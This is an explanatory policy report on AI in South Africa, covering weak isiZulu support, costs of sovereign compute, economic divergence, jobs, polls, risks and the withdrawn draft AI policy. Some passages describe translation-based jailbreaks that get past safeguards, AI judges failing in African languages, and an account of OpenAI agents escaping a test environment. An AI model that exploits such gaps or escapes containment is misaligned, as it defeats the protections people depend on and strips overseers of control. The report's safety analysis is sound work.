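The model then learns by repeatedly predicting the next token. Because there is less isiZulu text to train on, each word appears in fewer contexts, and the model makes more mistakes with grammar and meaning. It can apply some of what it learned from English, such as how to add fractions, but this helps less with local expressions or the words patients use to describe their symptoms. The isiZulu text that exists is also unrepresentative, because much of it is religious translations and official documents.

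In the last stage of training, people rate a model's answers so that it learns to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Few of those raters speak isiZulu. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 complied with about half of a set of harmful requests translated into isiZulu, compared with about 1% of the same requests in English. OpenAI has had three years to fix this, but the result still matters for Ramaphosa's evaluation plan, because testers who worked only in English would have thought the model's safeguards were excellent.

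Models also did much worse in African languages than in English on IrokoBench, a 2024 set of knowledge, mathematics and logic tests in 17 African languages, including isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sesotho. Some did better when researchers first machine-translated the questions into English, which suggests that the language of the questions, rather than missing knowledge, caused some of their errors. A clinic could do the same, but if "chest pain" were mistranslated, even an excellent model would be working from the wrong symptom. Newer models are better at African languages, so the gap is probably smaller now.

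Language seems to affect how many people use AI. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, usage is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text online, even after allowing for income and internet access. Commercial developers have little reason to support these languages quickly, because each has relatively few paying customers. IT-Online reported that Cassava intends to start with Swahili and move on to languages such as Zulu and Afrikaans later. The BRICS Science Academies Forum, which includes South Africa's academy, proposed that members cooperate on multilingual models trained on material from developing countries. That could spread the cost, although China and Russia have little need for models that work in South African languages such as isiXhosa.

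### Renting, running or training a model

Ramaphosa did not explain how much sovereign AI capacity he wanted, and the price depends almost entirely on the answer.

The cheapest way to get AI is to rent a foreign company's model. Penda's AI tool in Nairobi cost about four cents per patient. South Africa's public clinics receive roughly 100 million visits a year, so the same model at the same price would cost them about $4 million a year. The government could partly control how its staff used the model, but it couldn't control the model itself. The government would also depend on the supplier's reliability. On the day van Rooyen's article appeared, South African companies were struggling with a Microsoft outage that had lasted more than 15 hours.

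The next option is to run an open-weight model on computers in South Africa and adapt it to local needs. Cassava's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. If $720 million pays for 12,000 GPUs and their supporting infrastructure, each GPU costs $60,000. At that rate, a university could get a machine with eight GPUs, enough to run many open-weight models, for about $480,000. A national facility with 3,000 GPUs would cost $180 million. Staff, electricity and replacement chips would cost extra. South Africa would gain the control over data and local languages that open weights allow.

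To train a frontier model, South Africa would need many more chips. Leading American developers were already building clusters of 100,000 GPUs in 2024. At Cassava's apparent price, one such cluster would cost $6 billion, more than twice what the whole country spends on research and development in a year. The government would also have to hire scarce researchers away from the richest companies in the world, and repeat this effort for the next model.

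| Level | What South Africa would control | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a foreign model | How its own staff use it | $4 million a year for 100 million clinic visits |
| Running and adapting open-weight models | Its data, its copy of the model and any changes to it | $480,000 for a small machine; $180 million for 3,000 GPUs |
| Training a frontier model | The whole model, though not the supply of chips | At least $6 billion for the chips and buildings |

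These estimates are rough, but the levels differ so much in cost that even large errors would not change their order. The middle level looks like the best use of public money, at least for sensitive records and local languages. A small team could start with one machine and find out whether anyone uses its work before the government pays for thousands of chips. For ordinary office tasks, renting would usually be cheaper and would give staff better models. Frontier training makes little sense for South Africa alone at these prices.

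### How AI could widen the gap between countries

Most economists who have studied the question expect rich countries to gain more from AI, at least at first. Cerutti and colleagues estimated the difference with a model of the world economy. They began with how much AI might raise productivity in a benchmark country and scaled that figure for everyone else:

gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

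Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Access is 1 for a country that can get all the AI technology it needs, and less for one that can't. In the model, South Africa belongs to a group of emerging economies from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. In sectors that trade little with other countries, such as schools, shops and hospitals, this group has a preparedness of 0.50 and an exposure of 0.46, compared with 0.77 and 0.67 for the United States. The group's productivity gain in these sectors is therefore (0.50 × 0.46) ÷ (0.77 × 0.67), or about 45% of the American one. If export controls or a shortage of chips reduced the group's access to 0.5, its gain would fall to about 22% of the American one.

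In both main scenarios, every group of countries gains from AI, but those already ahead gain most. In the more optimistic one, the American economy is 5.4% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI, compared with 3.2% for South Africa's group and 2.7% for low-income countries. In the cautious one, the gains are 1.8%, 1.1% and 0.9%.

The extra inequality is small, however. If the average American started with ten times the income of the average South African, the optimistic scenario would raise the ratio to about 10.2. That would disappoint anyone who hopes South Africa will catch up, but it would hardly leave the country further behind.

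This divergence follows mostly from the researchers' assumption that gains are proportional to preparedness and exposure. They did not observe it in data on what AI has done. Exposure also counts only the jobs that people already have, so an AI tool that gives specialist advice in a district with no specialists would barely register, although poorer countries may have most to gain from such tools. On the other hand, the model has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out the profits that American AI companies would make from South African customers. It also leaves out unemployment, which is a serious omission for South Africa.

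In Cerutti and colleagues' model, better policy narrows the gap between rich countries and South Africa's group but does not close it. They raised the group's preparedness from 0.50 to 0.59, the level of Chile, its best-prepared member, and rich countries still gained more.

A more recent IMF paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), looked at what people do with AI, using samples of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, sorted by country and occupation. Fan and Nguyen estimated how much working time each conversation saved and multiplied it by the local wage. Changing a piece of software, for example, saved about 3.2 hours, which is worth about $165 for an American programmer on $51 an hour and $16 for someone on $5 an hour.

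Fan and Nguyen valued the time saved by using AI at 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. Dividing by GDP removes much of the effect of lower wages, so the remaining gap mostly reflects how many people use AI and for what. The gap is much wider than in Cerutti and colleagues' forecast. But the figures are from February 2026, when AI was still spreading, and time saved doesn't automatically become extra output.

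The figures may exaggerate the gap. Claude estimated how long each task would take, and Fan and Nguyen assumed, in effect, that Claude has the same share of AI conversations in every country. If Africans are more likely than people elsewhere to use ChatGPT or a chatbot inside WhatsApp, the method would miss a larger part of their gains than it would elsewhere. The estimated world total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion a year, which gives some idea of how uncertain the scaling is.

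Gains also differ within countries. Fan and Nguyen calculated an index that is close to 1 when almost all the time saved goes to the best-paid occupations, and 0 when occupations benefit in proportion to their size. It was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya and 0.98 in Tanzania. More unequal countries tended to have higher scores, which is a bad sign for South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world. The index was more likely to fall where English is an official language, as it is in South Africa, but that will do little for people who don't read English well.

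Other institutions give similar reasons for expecting divergence. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, notes that poorer economies have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, also projects larger gains for rich countries in the short run. South Africa is less exposed to this problem than most of Africa because it has large banks, insurers and law firms. But the people who work there are well paid, so the national average could keep up while most South Africans fell behind.

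The strongest warning comes from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which argued in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse decades in which poorer countries had been catching up. Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, explained that rich countries can use AI sooner and pay to retrain the workers it displaces. But UNDP said only that this reversal may happen, and its figures are for Asia and the Pacific, where it thought AI could add around two percentage points to growth each year. Over a decade, that would make the region's economy about 22% larger, whereas Cerutti and colleagues expected at most 3.5% for China and 3.0% for the group that includes India. These estimates of the total gain differ by a factor of six or seven, so a precise forecast of how countries will divide it deserves little trust.

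### Jobs, call centres and young people

South Africa is less able to absorb job losses than almost any other country. About a third of its workforce is unemployed, and the rate among people aged 15 to 24 who want work has been around 60% for years. Unemployment was this high before chatbots existed, so the national figures alone can't show AI's effect on it.

The South African government has paid incentives to attract call-centre work from Britain, the United States and Australia, because it employs young people who speak good English but have little experience or higher education. Schellekens names call centres among the jobs most exposed to AI, and warns that automating them threatens a traditional route out of poverty.

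The best evidence from inside a call centre, a study cited by Fan and Nguyen, is more encouraging for workers. An AI assistant raised customer-service agents' productivity by 15% on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. Many of the agents worked in the Philippines, one of South Africa's main competitors. This is good for a new recruit who keeps the job, but a centre where 1,000 people handled a fixed number of calls would then need only about 870. Employment would stay level only if lower costs attracted enough new work.

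AI's effect on wages depends on which part of a job it takes over. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF paper by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), describes two possibilities. If AI supplies the expertise, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers, more people can do the job but wages stagnate or fall. If AI takes the easy tasks, the remaining work becomes harder and better paid, and fewer people do it. In call centres, the second possibility would mean that a chatbot resets passwords while experienced staff deal with angry customers. School-leavers would lose the simple calls they now learn on.

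A third possibility is worse for South Africa. If a British company's chatbot can settle most complaints by itself, the company may no longer need a call centre abroad. South Africa's lower wages would stop being an advantage, and the savings would go to the British company and its AI supplier.

Some evidence suggests that young workers suffer first. UNDP reports that employment is already declining among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs. It also reports that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. But Schellekens notes that the age finding relies on American data, and lower wages give South African employers less reason to automate.

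Many of the poorest South Africans work on farms, on building sites or in other people's homes, where today's AI can do little. They are fairly safe from direct competition, but AI could make few of their tasks easier. The greater danger is to the better office and call-centre jobs that their children might have taken.

### Does cheap access spread the gains?

The main reason for optimism is that AI has become very cheap to use. The price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, according to Barhoumi and colleagues. Poor countries did not have to pay for the research, and many of their people can use a chatbot for free. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion after three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Well over 80% of the world's people live in those countries, so they are still underrepresented, but less than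 they were in the early years of many older technologies.

Whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use depends on how one measures the gap. The table combines data from Microsoft (2026) and TechCentral with second-quarter figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Share of working-age people using AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
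|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the two groups are growing at almost the same rate relative to their starting levels, and the South grew slightly faster in the second quarter. This looks more like a technology spreading everywhere from different starting points than one failing to reach the South.

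South Africans can also benefit from AI without using it themselves, if it makes the foreign software, medicines or engineering services they buy cheaper. In *AI meets trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that countries slow to adopt AI can gain from such imports, but that their own industries need to adopt it to stay competitive. South Africa could therefore have cheaper services but fewer jobs in the companies that used to provide them. Shoppers and pensioners would benefit, but a young person looking for a first job might not.

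Cerutti and colleagues didn't rule out leapfrogging. They cited M-PESA and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals were thought to need. DeepSeek's success helps South Africa, which can download the model. But DeepSeek is less useful as an example to copy, since it could draw on China's engineers and capital.

Falling prices can't remove the other obstacles. Barhoumi and colleagues report that uncertain rules, slow-moving organisations and a lack of trust now hold back adoption more than infrastructure does. If prices fell by another 99%, Penda's cost of four cents per patient would drop to 0.04 cents, saving South Africa's clinics nearly $4 million a year. The clinics would still need computers, digital records and nurses with enough time to read the advice.

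## Do only rich countries have reason to worry about advanced AI?

Opinion polls partly support The Irish Times's contrast between a fearful West and a hopeful South. People in poorer countries generally expect more good from AI than people in rich countries do, but many of them are worried too.

### What the polls found

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most useful survey for comparing countries. In the first half of 2025, the survey asked people in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Interviewers questioned people face to face in South Africa, India, Indonesia and Brazil, so the samples could include people who never go online.

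| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% | 34% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 43% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

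Attitudes in Western countries and the Global South overlap in these figures. Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, and South Africans answered much as Germans did. Indians seem the least worried, but a quarter of them gave no answer. Among those who did, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 33% in South Africa. "Equally both" is also hard to interpret, because people could choose it if they have strong mixed feelings or if they hardly care.

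American opinion has barely changed since. In June 2026, a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI and 9% mainly excited. The South African figures are more than a year older.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked about benefits and risks separately. It questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each. It asked how concerned they were about 13 possible harms, such as cyber attacks, misinformation and job losses. On average, 79% of people in rich countries and 78% in emerging economies were at least moderately concerned. The survey also asked, "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI compare to the risks?", usually naming a particular use such as health care. The benefits outweighed the risks for 69% of respondents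 in China, 55% in India, 51% in South Africa and 44% in Brazil, but only 37% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Respondents in emerging economies therefore differed from those in rich countries mainly in how much they hoped to benefit from AI.

But online surveys can badly misrepresent poorer countries. Polling companies recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer questions, and in a country where many people are offline, panel members are mostly educated city dwellers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Nigeria as an example from the Melbourne survey. The South African sample looks unusual too. 83% of respondents used AI on purpose at least every few months, but the face-to-face interviews a few months later found that 34% of South Africans had never heard of AI.

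The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between rich and emerging economies remained after they adjusted for age and education. The adjustment helps, but it can't account for the views of people who were never surveyed. A graduate in Johannesburg who uses AI at work may be more hopeful about it than a graduate in a small town with a poor internet connection.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and 52% agreed that such products make them nervous, so at least 11% agreed with both. Nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in India in a year, more than anywhere else, while excitement there rose by only two. The Melbourne survey found a similar change between 2022 and 2024, when the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell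 from 72% to 55% in India and from 71% to 44% in Brazil.

Jobs are a particular worry in poorer countries. South Africa was one of only five countries in the Melbourne survey where job losses were the top concern or tied for it. In a 2026 poll reported in The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, net concern about losing jobs to AI was +40 in India and +36 in Indonesia, but −44 in Sweden. Young people can have this fear and still have high hopes for AI. Researchers writing in Stuff, a South African technology site, reported that nearly 80% of the young people they surveyed in India, Nepal and eight African countries other than South Africa expected AI to improve their education.

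AI has also become a political issue outside the West. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including South Africa, India and Brazil. Just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security.

Ramaphosa's proposal for outside checks fits these opinions fairly well. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found majority support for international AI regulation in every country it covered. Choosing who does the checking may be harder. Poushter and colleagues found that 64% of South Africans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 57% trusted China, 50% the United States and 42% the European Union.

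### How the dangers reach a country that builds no frontier models

The polls are poor evidence about the dangers of AI, because people can be wrong about a technology they hardly know. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is better evidence. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the dangers on Ramaphosa's list can affect South Africa even if nobody there builds a frontier model.

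**Cyber attacks** cross borders most easily because organisations worldwide run much of the same software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker normally publishes a fix, which every user then has to install. Criminals look for organisations that haven't installed it. AI that finds flaws faster gives organisations less time to install fixes, and an understaffed South African municipality is likely to be slow. Bengio's team cites a competition in which AI found 77% of the flaws in a set of programs.

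In July 2021 a cyberattack stopped container handling for days at Durban and other South African ports run by the state company Transnet. In June 2024 criminals attacked the National Health Laboratory Service, which does blood tests for public hospitals and clinics. They deleted parts of its computer systems, including backups, and doctors had to get urgent results by telephone. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either attack, but both are evidence of weak defences, which AI would make easier to exploit.

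The poorest countries may be safer from this danger than South Africa because they still keep many records on paper, which can't be hacked. South Africa has computerised its ports, banks and laboratories but has too few security specialists to protect them all. AI can help defenders too, although they will benefit unequally. If a developer gives large software companies a new model before its release, those companies can fix flaws in programs that South Africans also use, but they won't fix software that a local contractor wrote for one provincial department. Break-ins like the one in July are a further risk, because agents like OpenAI's would have no reason to avoid a South African server.

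**Fraud and deepfakes** (realistic fake recordings of real people) don't require a frontier model. In 2023 fraudsters used fake videos of Leanne Manas, a presenter on South Africa's public broadcaster, to advertise products she had nothing to do with. Before the 2024 election, a fake video circulated in which Donald Trump seemed to endorse the party of former president Jacob Zuma, though there is no good evidence that it changed the result. Fraud is probably the more serious problem for now, because a convincing voice on the phone can persuade somebody to send money within seconds. AI models' poor isiZulu has given speakers of the language a little protection, since a clumsy message is easier to recognise as fake. As models improve in African languages, they will become more useful to criminals as well as to clinics.

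**Job losses** can also begin abroad, as when a British company replaces its call centre in Cape Town with a chatbot.

There is no known case of anyone using AI to carry out an attack with **biological weapons**. The worry is that a model could give an amateur guidance that only trained scientists have now. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out, according to the International AI Safety Report. The probability of such an attack is very uncertain, but an infectious disease released on one continent can reach the others by air within days, so it could harm people in rich and poor countries alike.

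Covid-19 showed how unequal the response to a pandemic could be. South Africa's excellent virologists helped identify the Omicron variant in November 2021, and other governments responded by banning flights from the region. By the end of that year, about one African in ten was fully vaccinated, compared with roughly seven in ten people in rich countries. Some South Africans with HIV would also be especially vulnerable to a new infection. In the same speech, Ramaphosa asked for stronger vaccine development and genomic surveillance (reading the genes of viruses to notice new ones early) (SAnews). Both would also help against a natural epidemic.

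**Loss of human control** means AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Bengio's team judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause it but were getting better at some of the necessary skills, such as recognising when they are being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, but staff regained control. If a future system could not be stopped, living far from its developer would be no protection. South Africa would also depend on foreign companies to notice the problem, report it and shut the system down. Ramaphosa warned against letting technology move "beyond our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it", but South Africa has very little of that capacity.

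### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some of the best-known African AI researchers think the industry's warnings draw attention to the wrong problems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, made this argument in 2023 with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands.

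The most famous example comes from Kenya. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Nairobi, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had earned less than $2 an hour reading and labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Some workers said the job had traumatised them. Safety for ChatGPT's users therefore depended partly on harm to Kenyan workers, which is a good reason to consider labour conditions when judging whether a model is safe.

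In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist also born in Ethiopia, argued that AI from Western companies often suits African problems badly, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Bias is part of this argument, because a system trained mostly on data from elsewhere may make more mistakes about Africans, who have little power to get the system corrected.

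Harms such as poor pay for data workers have already happened, and a government with few specialists has to choose what they work on. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, but a danger can be serious before it has hurt anyone, and waiting for proof is a bad policy if the first disaster could be irreversible. Several of the companies that pay data workers badly also build frontier models, so a regulator able to inspect them could look into both problems.

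In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from other problems with AI. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risks from AI increased worry about catastrophe but didn't reduce worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't cover how African governments spend their money or which problems foreign donors choose to fund.

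Other researchers argue that poorer countries have the most to fear from a catastrophe. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* mainly argues that Africa's long-term development depends on a stable world. It comes from ISS African Futures, a forecasting programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa. In the programme's worst scenario to 2050, a series of wars causes African incomes and poverty to stagnate or worsen. Such a breakdown can harm a country even if it has no AI industry.

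The scenario shows how Africa might suffer if international order collapsed, but it is weak evidence that AI will cause the collapse. ISS African Futures concedes that the scenario does not yet deal adequately with AI outside human control. The scenario also relies on a separate forecast that AI could outperform people at most intellectual tasks by 2027. The argument could still hold if that date is too early, because Africa would remain exposed if AI reached that level ten years later.

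ISS African Futures sees hope in the rivalry between the United States and China. It puts the gap between them in AI at about seven months and compares this near-equality with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons once both had them and both were afraid. But close rivals may also race harder, and the nuclear precedent offers little to countries that want a larger voice. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire such weapons. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its own, and countries without them have complained ever since that the five have not disarmed. A similar agreement on AI could make Africans safer but leave control with a few powerful countries, which is the outcome the BRICS governments least want.

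The programme's position on open-weight models creates a more immediate conflict with those governments. It would end the release of the most capable ones, because a terrorist group could modify them and nobody could switch them off. It names OpenAI as an example of the open approach, which is odd because OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed. The argument is sound, but a foreign company would control the off switch for a closed model, which is the dependence that Birhane warned about. A limit that applied only above a certain level of danger would reduce the conflict, because AI tools that assist nurses or teach mathematics can run on much weaker models.

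*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), by the Kenyan legal researcher Cecil Abungu and colleagues, argues that governments in the Global South have their own interests in how the world governs such systems and urges them not to leave the matter to the countries that build them. South Africa alone has little influence over a laboratory in California, so a finance minister might consider worrying about advanced AI a waste of effort. A large group of countries would have more influence because the companies want their people as customers.

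The two camps are closer than their argument suggests. Rachel Adams, who argues in *The New Empire of AI* that AI is deepening global inequality, founded a research organisation called the Global Center on AI Governance. Samuel Segun, a senior researcher there, led a white paper on an African agenda for AI safety. He and the other contributors count election deepfakes, lost jobs, dependence on foreign companies and a shortage of computing power as safety problems, and they want an African AI safety institute and tests in at least 25 African languages. The centre has since set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. Canadian and British public bodies support the hub, so foreign money partly funds this research into Africa's dependence.

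A broad definition of AI safety makes it easier for African governments to care about the subject, but it can also obscure hard choices about spending. Backups, trained security staff and disease surveillance are useful in both ordinary and catastrophic emergencies. But better pay for data workers would not help control a powerful AI agent, nor would testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge help those workers, so a government has to decide how much to spend on each.

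### What English-language safety tests miss

A model can pass a safety test in English and still fail it in isiZulu, because developers do most of their safety training in English. GPT-4 did this in 2023, though it is an old model and the result was an extreme case.

Averages can hide the problem even when testers include other languages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they try 950 requests in English and 50 in African languages. If the safeguards fail for 1% of the English requests and 40% of those in African languages, the overall failure rate is only about 3%. A government would have to see the results for each language to notice that its citizens had much weaker protection.

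Checks on a model's answers may fail as well. Because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, testers often use another AI model to judge them. If that model understands isiZulu poorly, it may mark a harmful answer as safe or mistake nonsense for a refusal. Companies also use automatic filters to detect misuse after release, and these can have the same weakness.

Translating an English test solves only part of this, because many South Africans switch between languages within a sentence, which a formal translation won't reproduce. Some dangers are also local. A tester in California may not recognise a rumour that could start violence against Zimbabwean shopkeepers in Soweto, or a fraud that imitates a message about a social grant. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, for example if a model misunderstands a question about medicine and refuses to answer.

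In 2025, government testers from Singapore, Kenya and several other countries tried two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in East Africa. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The gaps were much smaller than in the isiZulu result, but Kiswahili is an easier case because it has far more speakers and text online than most African languages. People also still had to check the AI judge's decisions.

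A high failure rate doesn't always mean great danger, because a model that writes poor isiZulu may answer a dangerous technical question too confusedly to be useful. This limits the harm from biological or cyber advice more than from fraud or incitement, where a short, simple message can be enough. The protection also weakens as models improve, because a model can become fluent in a language before its developer has made it safe in that language. Finding such failures requires testers who speak the language and know how it is used locally, and South Africa has far more of these people than any frontier developer.

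## What has the South African government done about AI itself?

When Ramaphosa told BRICS leaders that governance must keep pace with AI, South Africa had no AI policy. The government had published a draft in April 2026 but withdrawn it 16 days later, after journalists found that some of its references did not exist. A new draft is unlikely before March 2027.

### The invented references

South African officials started work on AI policy in 2020, according to ITWeb. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies set up an expert advisory council in April 2024 and published a National AI Policy Framework on 25 October that year, as Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* reported. The framework listed subjects for a later policy to cover, such as training, digital infrastructure and ethics. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024), in *Scaffolding for the South Africa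 National AI Policy Framework*, wanted clearer plans for carrying it out. The Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa’s AI dilemma* criticised the department for not publishing the framework in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal.

Cabinet approved a full draft AI policy in March 2026, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published it in the Gazette on 10 April for public comment until 10 June. On 25 April the news site News24 reported that the draft cited articles that did not exist. Malatsi confirmed this the next day and withdrew the draft, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

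He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Language models learn to produce likely text, so they can combine a plausible author, title and journal into a citation for an article that doesn't exist.

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) formally retracted the draft "in its entirety" on 12 June.

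The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said up to six references in its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) were invented, ITWeb reported. The reference list has 67 entries, but 28 are comments that companies, public bodies and individuals submitted on the 2024 framework. Six would be about 15% of the other 39.

The invented articles probably had little influence on the proposals, because the department cited hardly any evidence for them. Of the draft's 24 footnotes, 22 support definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning. The draft gives no source for its claim that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or for its choice of new institutions. Nobody seems to have checked the timetable either, since it scheduled the final policy for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft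 appeared.

### No new draft before March 2027

In May Malatsi set up an independent panel of experts to review the policy, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). At that point the department planned to send a new version to Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it for comment in January. By September Malatsi was promising only to get it to Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The drafting team's deadline was 30 November, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). But *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the department will not release the text until Cabinet approves it for comment.

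Members of Parliament have had trouble learning more about the new policy. In November officials told the communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Its chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, had argued in July that good governance gives a country an advantage in AI (Mzekandaba, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*, 2026). Unlike a policy alone, an Act could bind companies, but it might take a long time. The government introduced its data protection bill in 2009, and the resulting law did not become fully enforceable until 2021.

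In early December the government had still not published a new draft, and there was no sign of a budget for implementing the policy. If Cabinet approves the text at the end of March and the public again gets 60 days to comment, the comment period will close in late May 2027, almost a year after the original deadline. The department would then have to revise the policy before finalising it.

### What the April draft would have done about risk

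The withdrawn draft is still the fullest account of what the government wanted to do. In *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, the law firm Fasken expected the general direction to survive because the 2024 framework remains in place.

The department proposed stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, an approach it took partly from the European Union's AI Act. The draft divided risks into unacceptable, high, medium and low. It gave power grids, water systems, credit scoring, law enforcement and health care as examples of high-risk areas. But it had no list of unacceptable uses and no test for deciding which category a product belonged to, so a company could not have told from it which rules it would face.

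Organisations using AI for important decisions would have had to explain those decisions and name somebody responsible for them. Critical systems would have needed "built-in safety brakes" and permanent human control. The department also wanted to create seven new bodies.

| Proposed body | Main job |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate AI policy across government |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
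| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit AI systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge decisions made with AI |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate victims when liability is unclear |
| National AI Safety Institute | Work on safety science with foreign institutes and write guidelines |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track how efficiently public services work |

Existing regulators would have kept their own fields, such as competition and finance. The new ones would have overlapped, since the Ethics Board and the Regulatory Authority were both meant to police fairness. The draft did not estimate the cost of any of the new bodies. It modelled the superfund on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates crash victims from a fuel levy and has had severe financial problems for years. In *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy*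 (2026), DLA Piper asked who would pay for the AI version, which has no obvious equivalent of a fuel levy.

The draft contained very little about frontier models. In a section on research and innovation, the department noted that some "highly capable" models "present unpredictable risks" and would need different regulatory thresholds, which it left to later policy. The proposed Safety Institute resembles the evaluator Ramaphosa later asked for, but the draft did not give it the job of testing particular models or the power to block one.

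### What it offered for development

The draft's vision was "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". Schools would teach pupils about AI from an early age, and the government would retrain workers in industries such as mining, farming and finance. There would be national data centres, shared supercomputers and better internet access in rural areas. New AI companies could receive grants, tax breaks and free computing time. The department also hoped to use AI for live translation between all 12 official languages.

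It left some of the hardest choices unresolved. It proposed using foreign cloud services and offshore computing to spare the local electricity supply, but also gave "a contrary view", that depending on foreign infrastructure puts sensitive data at risk, and called for local investment as well. It described local personal data as a public good, which is hard to reconcile with the strict privacy rules it proposed a few pages later.

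DLA Piper thought the draft treated AI mainly as a technology to govern and did too little to build an industry. The criticism is fair on the detail, because the department named the bodies that would supervise companies but not how much money companies would get. But the government did not seem afraid of AI. Growth came first in the draft's vision, and most of the safeguards dealt with unfair decisions and misuse of data, not with slowing the technology down.

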